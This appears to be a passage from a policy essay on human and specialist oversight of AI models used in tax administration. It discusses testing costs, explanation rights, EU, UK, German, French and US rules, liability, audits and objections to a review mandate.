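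Writing reasons for every taxpayer would be expensive. At ten minutes each, a million notices would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly a hundred people working full time for a year. If specialists wrote reasons only on request, and 2% of taxpayers asked, two people could do the work. Specialists could also write a standard paragraph for each rule in advance and have the program insert the taxpayer's dates and amounts. But the program can choose the right paragraph only if it records which rule it applied, and an opaque model doesn't.

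Specialists can also test an opaque model against cases they have worked out independently. Because they know which facts should matter, they can add metamorphic tests, which change a fact and check whether the model's answer responds correctly. For instance, changing the length of a holding from 23 months to 24 should produce the exemption, and changing the company's industry should make no difference.

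Testing can establish how often a model is right, but it takes many cases. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a thousand, the specialists need n randomly chosen cases without a single error, where

0.999ⁿ = 0.05

This gives n ≈ 2,995. At an hour per case and $1,000 an hour, the test would cost about $3 million, and the authority would need a new one whenever the law or the model changed significantly. Even then, the remaining errors could all fall on one small group, such as expatriates. Reading a coded condition is far cheaper, because a specialist who sees "at least 24 months" knows how it applies to every company.

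Guglyuvatyy proposes an independent AI system that would audit the tax authority's decisions and explain them to taxpayers, citing statutes and precedents. Human officials would still make the final decision. Such a system could find inconsistencies in far more cases than people could read. But if it can calculate the tax reliably from readable rules, the authority could use it for the original decision. If it can only infer why an opaque model reached its result, it has the same limitation as a specialist.

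### Openness in legislation and explanation in court

Kuźniacki and Hadwick propose a different way to make up for a missing explanation, which is openness in legislation. If the law clearly describes which systems the tax authority uses, what data they process and how the authority guards against bias, taxpayers need less explanation in court. If the law is vague, courts have to demand more. Openness is meant to prevent problems and explanation to remedy them, and policy-makers can decide how much to rely on each.

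This works better for some mistakes than for others. If a published rule required two full years on the day of the dividend, a company's adviser could object before the company paid anything. But the widow could not learn from any statute or regulation that the program had the wrong date for her husband's death. She could learn it from an explanation in court, if she got that far. She might hire a lawyer with $25,500 at stake, but somebody with a $300 error almost certainly wouldn't, and would pay the wrong amount if the system gave explanations only in court.

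The proposal draws on a 2021 judgment of the Slovak Constitutional Court about eKasa, a system that sends cash register data to the tax authority, which analyzed it with machine learning. The court objected to "an impersonal state whose decisions are inexplicable" and for which nobody is responsible. It prescribed openness, outside supervision such as independent audits, and protection for individuals, for instance through access to the system's logic. Kuźniacki and Hadwick infer from the judgment that more of one safeguard can partly make up for less of another. But the court asked for all of them, and it listed audits by specialists in addition to the individual's explanation, not as a replacement for it.

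A specialist's check can still help explain the model or a particular tax bill, but a certificate marked only "approved" explains neither. If the specialists publish how they read each doubtful provision, the public learns more about the model before any dispute. If they write reasons for a particular bill, the taxpayer and the court can examine those reasons.

### Trade secrets and tax secrecy

Secrecy can prevent both openness and explanation. A company that sells a model to a tax authority may refuse to disclose the model's code, its training data or the weight it gives to each fact. Kuźniacki and Hadwick take their example from American criminal law. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, wanted to know how a commercial program called COMPAS had assessed his risk of reoffending. The company invoked trade secrecy, and the state's supreme court found no violation of his rights because he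 could check the data that went into the program.

Access to the data would have been enough for the widow, whose problem was a wrong date. It would not have helped the company with the dividend, because its purchase and payment dates were correct and the error was in the rule the program applied to them.

Tax authorities keep their methods secret on the grounds that disclosure would help people evade tax. This secrecy is separate from their duty to keep taxpayers' information confidential. A Dutch court rejected a similar defense of secrecy in its judgment on the SyRI system. When an authority buys its model from a private firm, the taxpayer can face both the authority's secrecy and the firm's.

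Kuźniacki and Hadwick reply that France and Belgium have published regulations describing some of their AI tools, and that the French one also lists its sources of data. They conclude that this openness does not harm enforcement. Two countries that chose to publish are encouraging examples, but without figures on tax collection they don't show that disclosure had no effect. The argument about fairness is more persuasive. Experienced advisers can already work out many of the signs that lead to an audit, so secrecy mainly disadvantages people who can't afford such advisers.

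The case for secrecy is much weaker for a tax-law model than for a risk score. Someone who learns that a risk score treats a long distance between home and childcare as suspicious could give a false address, whereas a company that learns it must hold its shares for two years, and does so, is following the law. An authority may still reasonably keep a loophole finder's results secret until the legislature has had time to act. Commercial tax software also remains a problem, because its makers have trade secrets to protect even though the law they encode is public.

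Specialists have one advantage over an explanation when the code is secret. An authority or a software firm can show them the code in confidence, so they can find errors in rules that the public never sees. But the same confidentiality prevents them from telling a taxpayer which rule decided her case. Courts can sometimes get around this by appointing an expert. Kuźniacki and Hadwick point out that judges already do this for DNA sequencing, which they can't do themselves. An expert with access to the program could tell the judge that it requires two full years before the dividend, and the judge could then decide whether the law requires the same.

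## Whether the law requires specialists, and whether it should

Courts appoint experts after a dispute has begun. Under step 6 of the argument, the law would require specialists much earlier, during the development of any tax-law model that explains its results poorly. None of the rules in the table requires this.

| Rule | Build-time review | Case-time review | Tax knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Only a duty to make later oversight possible | Yes, for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Not mentioned |
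| EU data protection law on automated decisions | No | Often, if the person asks | Not mentioned |
| French constitutional ruling of 2018 | Yes, for programs that revise their own rules | Yes, if the person appeals | Not mentioned |
| German fiscal code | Regular review of risk systems | Yes, for some cases | Implied, since tax officials do the work |
| UK Finance Act 2020, section 103 | No | No | Not mentioned |
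| UK data legislation of 2025 | No | Yes, if the person asks | Not mentioned |
| US budget office memorandum of 2025 | Testing before use | Yes, for high-impact systems | Training, but not specifically in tax law |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires builders to design these systems so that people can oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system, and they must be aware of automation bias. A builder could meet these requirements without having a tax lawyer read any of the system's rules.

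Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The legislature wrote no similar rule for tax. According to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, Article 26(2) also requires organizations that use any high-risk system to choose overseers with competence, training and authority. A court might decide that competence to oversee a tax system includes knowing tax law, but a tax authority could argue that training in the software is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the Act, by focusing on builders, doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias. A builder can warn an official about the bias, but can't give her more time if she has only three minutes per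 case.

Even these duties probably won't apply to most tax-law models. The EU AI Act's *Recital 59* states that systems tax authorities use in administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this to non-punitive compliance checks. A system that the same authority uses to investigate tax crimes can still be high-risk, for instance if it profiles suspects.

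The line between administrative and criminal penalties is not always clear, because a national legislature can't make a penalty administrative just by calling it that. Courts look at how national law classifies the offense, the nature of the offense and the severity of the penalty. *Åkerberg Fransson*, one of the cases the Commission cites, concerned a Swedish fisherman who had paid tax surcharges and then faced prosecution over the same returns.

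The category also depends on who uses the model. The EU AI Act (2024) lists as high-risk any system that helps a judicial authority interpret the law and apply it to facts. A model could therefore be high-risk if a tax court used it to decide whether the company with the dividend qualified for its exemption, but probably not if the tax authority used it to refuse the exemption. The Act also lists systems that decide whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, so a tax authority that pays childcare benefits may have high-risk systems in one department and none in another.

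Hand-coded calculators may fall outside the Act, since another recital excludes systems that only execute rules defined solely by people. In the system built by Han and colleagues, a language model writes the rules and an ordinary program executes them. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers this kind of system, because the finished program makes no inferences but people did not define its rules.

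According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk under the draft guidelines, although a high-risk system must have it to comply. An authority therefore can't avoid the duties for high-risk systems by adding a reviewer, and Article 14 doesn't require a reviewer for a system outside the high-risk list, even if nobody supervises it.

The oversight duty is also not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. Systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The regulation also weakened organizations' general duty to train staff, from ensuring that staff understand AI to taking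 measures that support their understanding.

### Automated decisions and the right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A member state can authorize such decisions by law if it also provides suitable safeguards. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so the widow with the wrong tax bill could invoke it, but the company with the dividend could not.

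In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied scores to banks. The court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Article 22 would probably still apply, then, if a tax official only copied a model's figure into a notice.

In February 2025 the court ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the customer had a right to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not satisfy that right, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result could be enough. Such an explanation would have led the widow straight to the error in the year of her husband's death. If the firm claims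 a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the customer's.

This right belongs to people subject to automated decisions, so a taxpayer may lose it if a specialist genuinely decides her case. She would then have to rely on the ordinary duty of officials to give reasons, which varies by country. In the UK, the common law appears to impose no general duty of that kind, according to Nathwani (2024) in *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*.

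In February 2020, the Hague District Court went further and held that the legislation behind a Dutch system, SyRI, violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. SyRI combined data from several government bodies to estimate people's risk of welfare fraud, and the authorities did not notify those they assessed. According to Wolters Kluwer, the court objected that the legislation did not indicate which objective facts could justify concluding that someone was a higher risk. The type of algorithm and the method of analysis were also undisclosed. Nathwani notes that the court found no deep learning in SyRI, so the objection was not limited to the most complicated models.

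Part of the objection to SyRI, a risk-scoring system, is easier to answer for a tax-law model because the tax statute already lists the facts that matter. But the court wanted the law itself to make the system understandable. Knowing that experts had approved SyRI would not have helped anyone find out which facts raised their score.

The French Constitutional Council came closest to requiring build-time review. In June 2018 it considered a law that lets public bodies base individual decisions solely on an algorithm. The Council approved the law partly because the person affected can appeal to the administration, which must not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. It also required the public body to have enough command of the algorithm to explain to that person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied. It therefore concluded that a public body can't rely solely on an algorithm that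 revises its own rules without the body's control and validation.

A learned model that retrained every night on new returns would fail this test unless somebody validated each change. A model trained once and then frozen doesn't revise its rules, but the authority would still have to explain it in detail. The ruling doesn't specify who must validate the changes. A data scientist might satisfy the test by confirming that accuracy had not fallen, even if the new rules had dropped an exception in the tax code.

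### Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States

Germany lets its tax offices issue assessments entirely by computer when there is no reason to involve an official. Taxpayers can create a reason by writing in a free-text field on the return. The company with the dividend could use this field to explain that it meant to keep its shares for the full two years, and an official would then have to look at the case. This is an inexpensive way to get human review during assessment where the law is in doubt, but it works only for taxpayers who know about the doubt.

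Section 88(5) of the German fiscal code governs the systems that pick returns for further examination. Officials must examine the flagged returns and a sufficient random sample of others, and must be able to select returns on their own initiative. The authorities must also regularly review whether the systems meet their objectives. The random sample matters most for finding mistakes, because officials would otherwise miss errors in returns that the system does not flag. Nathwani considers the provision narrow but a useful example of a legislature dealing specifically with such systems.

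UK law has moved in the other direction. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 allows HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, to do anything an officer can do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". This removes a requirement for a person without adding a check. Its scope is uncertain. Some powers depend on an officer's opinion, such as what penalty is appropriate, and Nathwani reports that some computer scientists doubt a computer can have an opinion. In *Marano v HMRC* (2024), Lady Justice Asplin wrote in the Court of Appeal that "Section 103 is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". Both sides in that case agreed that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves.

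The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. It treats a decision as automated if no person was meaningfully involved, and permits most such decisions as long as people can learn about them, make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An official who approves decisions without considering them, at least, is not meaningfully involved. But the person who intervenes does so after the program has been built, and the Act doesn't require them to know any tax law.

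In the United States, the main federal policy is a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies, including the IRS, must test such systems before use, train the people who operate them, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Tax lawyers could read the rules as part of this testing, but the memorandum doesn't require it. The memorandum also doesn't cover the commercial software that most Americans use to prepare their returns.

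A mandate would also need people to carry it out. According to a TaxProf Blog (2026) review of an article by Mazur on modernizing the IRS, the agency has tried for decades to replace obsolete systems, but its efforts have failed because of unstable funding, political interference and shifting priorities. Mazur warns that agencies may adopt tools faster than they develop the capacity to oversee them.

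### What reformers propose

Recent proposals mostly ask for human oversight rather than for specialists when systems are built. In *Automation Without Abdication*, part of a 2026 symposium listed on TaxProf Blog, Emily Wielk and Chintal Shah of the Bipartisan Policy Center argue for preserving such oversight. In *Governing AI in Tax Administration*, Shams (2026) compares British, Dutch and European human rights law and finds that all three set at least four conditions for automation: a clear basis in legislation, openness that people can understand, meaningful human oversight and an effective way to correct mistakes. By this standard, section 103 authorizes automation without supplying the conditions for it.

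The comparison covers audit selection, fraud detection and automated penalties, so it applies only indirectly to models that calculate tax. But treating oversight as one of four conditions fits the evidence on explanations. The widow needed redress, which no amount of oversight before release would have given her.

Nathwani wrote the paper for the Tax Law Review Committee of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute that published it but takes no corporate view on it. The paper is mainly about learned systems that make decisions involving discretion. It recommends that Parliament explicitly authorize such systems, decide where HMRC may not use them, and give taxpayers enforceable rights. Existing codes of ethics don't provide such rights, and the HMRC Charter only describes standards to which HMRC "will aspire". Under the proposal, taxpayers would learn when AI had made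 a decision that directly affected them, and why. Nathwani accepts that this may at first limit HMRC to simpler models whose reasoning people can follow.

The paper casts doubt on putting an official between the model and the taxpayer. An official who vets an opaque model's decision can only guess at the model's reasons, and may become reluctant to overturn the decision. Thoroughly redoing every decision wastes the money that the model was meant to save and loses the model's consistency.

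Nathwani proposes using officials for a limited time to measure the model's errors. In a first period after launch, they would decide perhaps half the cases from the same information as the model, without seeing its answer. HMRC would compare the two sets of decisions and check the differences against an acceptable error range published in advance. If the model stayed within the range, the officials' share would fall to perhaps a quarter in a second period, and annual audits would follow.

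Suppose the model sets 2,000 penalties in the first period and officers independently decide 1,000 of the same cases. If 40 of their decisions differ materially from the model's, the disagreement rate is 4%. That rate should be compared with how often two officers would differ from each other. If they would differ in 6% of cases, the model's penalties match an officer's at least as often as two officers' penalties match each other. HMRC would therefore need to give some of the cases to two officers to measure how often they differ.

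This is a much better design than having an officer sign off the model's decisions, because it prevents automation bias and produces a published number. Its weakness is that officers who found a problem could not stop the Commissioners who run HMRC from using the model. After a bad result, the Commissioners could retrain the model, withdraw it or carry on using it, though they would have to publish their decision. The method would also miss a mistake that the officers share with the model, such as a misreading in HMRC's own manual.

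### When to require a specialist

Step 6 would require specialists when a model explains its results poorly. This would miss models that have wrong rules but explain them well. A firm could also avoid the requirement by attaching a fluent paragraph to every result, which a language model can write for almost nothing. The regulator would then have to judge whether the paragraphs accurately described what the program did, which is harder than checking the tax rules directly.

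A duty scaled to how much interpretation a rule needs would be harder to evade. British penalties show the range. Someone who files a return seven months late owes £100, then £10 a day for 90 days, then the higher of £300 and 5% of the tax. With £2,000 of tax due, this comes to:

£100 + (90 × £10) + £300 = £1,300

A programmer can code this from the schedule. By contrast, the penalty for failing to disclose a tax-avoidance scheme is up to £600 a day for the initial period. The amount depends on all relevant considerations, including what would deter others, and it can rise to £1 million if the normal maximum seems inappropriately low. If a program should set that penalty at all, specialists would need to decide which considerations count and how much.

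Even the simple schedule contained a legal problem. HMRC may charge the daily £10 only if it decides that the penalty should be payable, and taxpayers argued in court that a computer applying a blanket policy had not made that decision. The courts accepted that HMRC could decide once for everybody. A programmer would have been unlikely to spot that question in a line of code that multiplies 90 by 10. A specialist therefore has to sort the provisions first under a scaled duty, but most of the simple ones then need no further attention.

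The duty also has to continue after release, because a single certificate at launch would not catch later changes in an assistant's answers. The Tax Adviser's *AI Risk Register for Tax Authorities* (2026) describes "policy drift", in which an assistant gradually gives different answers from the official guidance on who qualifies for education credits. Taxpayers come to understand the rule differently, although nobody has changed it. The suggested controls include checking that answers match official policy, managing updates to the model and having people oversee the guidance it gives.

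### Publication, liability and audit

Publishing the code and its tests lets outsiders do some of the checking. Catala's developers found the missing overseas exception in the French benefits simulator because anyone could read the file. Lawsky points out that people can also use the published Direct File code to build visual tools for readers who don't know programming.

But publishing the code doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. A popular deduction will attract more attention than a rule for residents of American Samoa, and an error may already have affected people by the time someone finds it. Commercial firms will resist publishing their code, and a tax lawyer would learn very little from the fitted numbers in a machine-learning model.

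Shared tests would be less of a burden on the firms. The IRS already makes software companies send it a set of test returns before it accepts real ones, mainly to check format and arithmetic. It could add cases that tax specialists design around difficult provisions, such as one about a filer with excluded foreign earnings, and keep some of them secret so that firms could not write code just to pass. One group of specialists would then test every product on the market. Even the secret cases would not show how a product handles facts that the specialists did not think to include.

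Liability rules instead let firms choose their methods and make them pay for wrong results. A firm would hire specialists wherever they prevented more loss than they cost. Courts are unlikely to let organizations blame the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Nathwani discusses, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

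Bloomberg Government's *Don’t Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* makes a similar argument about professionals' own use of AI. It compares AI to a calculator and treats relying on it without verification as a failure of personal competence. That standard is reasonable for a tax lawyer who files a brief with an invented citation, but less so for an ordinary filer, who bought the software because she could not verify the result herself.

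Liability works poorly for errors in the taxpayer's favor. Suppose 1,000 expatriates each underpay $8,400 because of the faulty deduction cap, and the IRS catches ten of them. They owe the missing tax anyway, so the software firm might have to reimburse each for $1,000 of interest and penalties:

lost revenue = 1,000 × $8,400 = $8.4 million

cost to the firm = 10 × $1,000 = $10,000

A firm that considered only its own liability would pay for at most ten hours of a $1,000-an-hour lawyer to prevent the treasury from losing $8.4 million. Making the firm liable to the treasury for the whole sum would correct the incentive, but might also drive smaller firms out of the market. Firms also have too little incentive to prevent errors against taxpayers when each person loses too little to sue.

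When the tax authority itself supplies the model, liability could mean holding the authority to the model's answers. Nathwani asks whether HMRC should be bound by guidance from its own language model, and leaves the question open. Being bound would give HMRC a strong reason to check the guidance. But Wolters Kluwer points out that constitutions such as those of France and Poland require tax rules to be set by statute, so a chatbot's mistake can't easily create an exemption. The authority could instead collect the correct tax and waive penalties and interest for anyone who relied on the answer.

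Independent audit would give the check to someone who neither built the model nor needs it to launch on time. The Slovak Constitutional Court's ruling on eKasa supports this role because it required supervision before and after a tax authority puts a system into use. Leahey (2025), in *Week in Insights*, similarly concludes from an audit of the Australian tax office's AI that monitoring and ethical assessment in the United States should begin at the same time as the models. Bloomberg Government's *An AI-Powered Automated Tax Code Must Uphold Core Principles* goes further and includes preclearance among its principles.

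An auditor who can prevent a release, read the rules and call on tax specialists is a full human check on the model, and may be a better one than an employee whose bonus depends on the launch. But an auditor who examines only procedures could confirm that a firm holds review meetings and still miss the wrong income figure. An audit is useful when someone who knows tax law reads the code, so auditing is a way of organizing specialists rather than doing without them. Publication and liability can supplement audits, especially for errors that emerge after release.

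### Objections to a mandate

The most common objection is that a legal duty would lead specialists to sign off on a model's answers without scrutinizing them, because a firm in a hurry would hire the reviewer who signs fastest. In lecture notes on AI in tax administration, Byrnes warns of a person placed at the end of an automated process with no realistic ability to challenge it. Green's criticism of oversight policies also applies if the law only requires that a review take place.

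Supporters can answer by tying the duty to results that a regulator can verify. The law could require a firm to show how many planted errors its reviewers found, publish their reading of each doubtful provision, and keep every objection with the programmers' reply. If a reviewer found only two of 20 planted errors, the firm would then have a problem even if he had signed his approval. These checks would cost more than a signature, and regulators would need their own tax specialists to judge whether the planted errors were realistic.

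Another objection is that reviewers would take the blame for decisions made above them. In an article for Austaxpolicy, Guglyuvatyy points out that responsibility for an AI-influenced decision can already be spread among developers, vendors, policymakers and officials. A named lawyer would be easy for them all to blame. Lawyers who feared this might refuse to approve anything doubtful, which could delay a tax program until after the filing season, when it would be of little use.

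The law could limit a reviewer's responsibility to the provisions they examined and the version they saw. If a manager overruled an objection, the manager's name would go on the record and responsibility would pass to the organization. In Robodebt, officials went ahead despite correct legal advice, which shows why such a record matters. Besides approving or refusing, reviewers would also need to be able to approve the program's reading of a provision as defensible while requiring the program to tell users about the other reading.

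The objection about competition is harder to answer, because much of the cost of review doesn't depend on how many users a firm has. If a careful review takes 500 hours at $1,000 an hour, a firm with 10 million users pays 5 cents per user, and a firm with 5,000 users pays $100 per user. The large firm might therefore welcome the mandate.

Exempting small firms from specialist review would protect competition but put their customers at greater risk. EU law already makes some allowances for small firms, and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act extended lower maximum fines to somewhat larger companies. But a wrong deduction costs a filer just as much when the software comes from a small firm. Sharing the cost of review would be fairer. A tax authority could have specialists review a public set of coded rules each year and let any firm use it, so that a small firm would need its own review only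 for the parts it changed. The authority would have to accept corrections from outside, because an error in the shared rules could affect the customers of every firm that used them.
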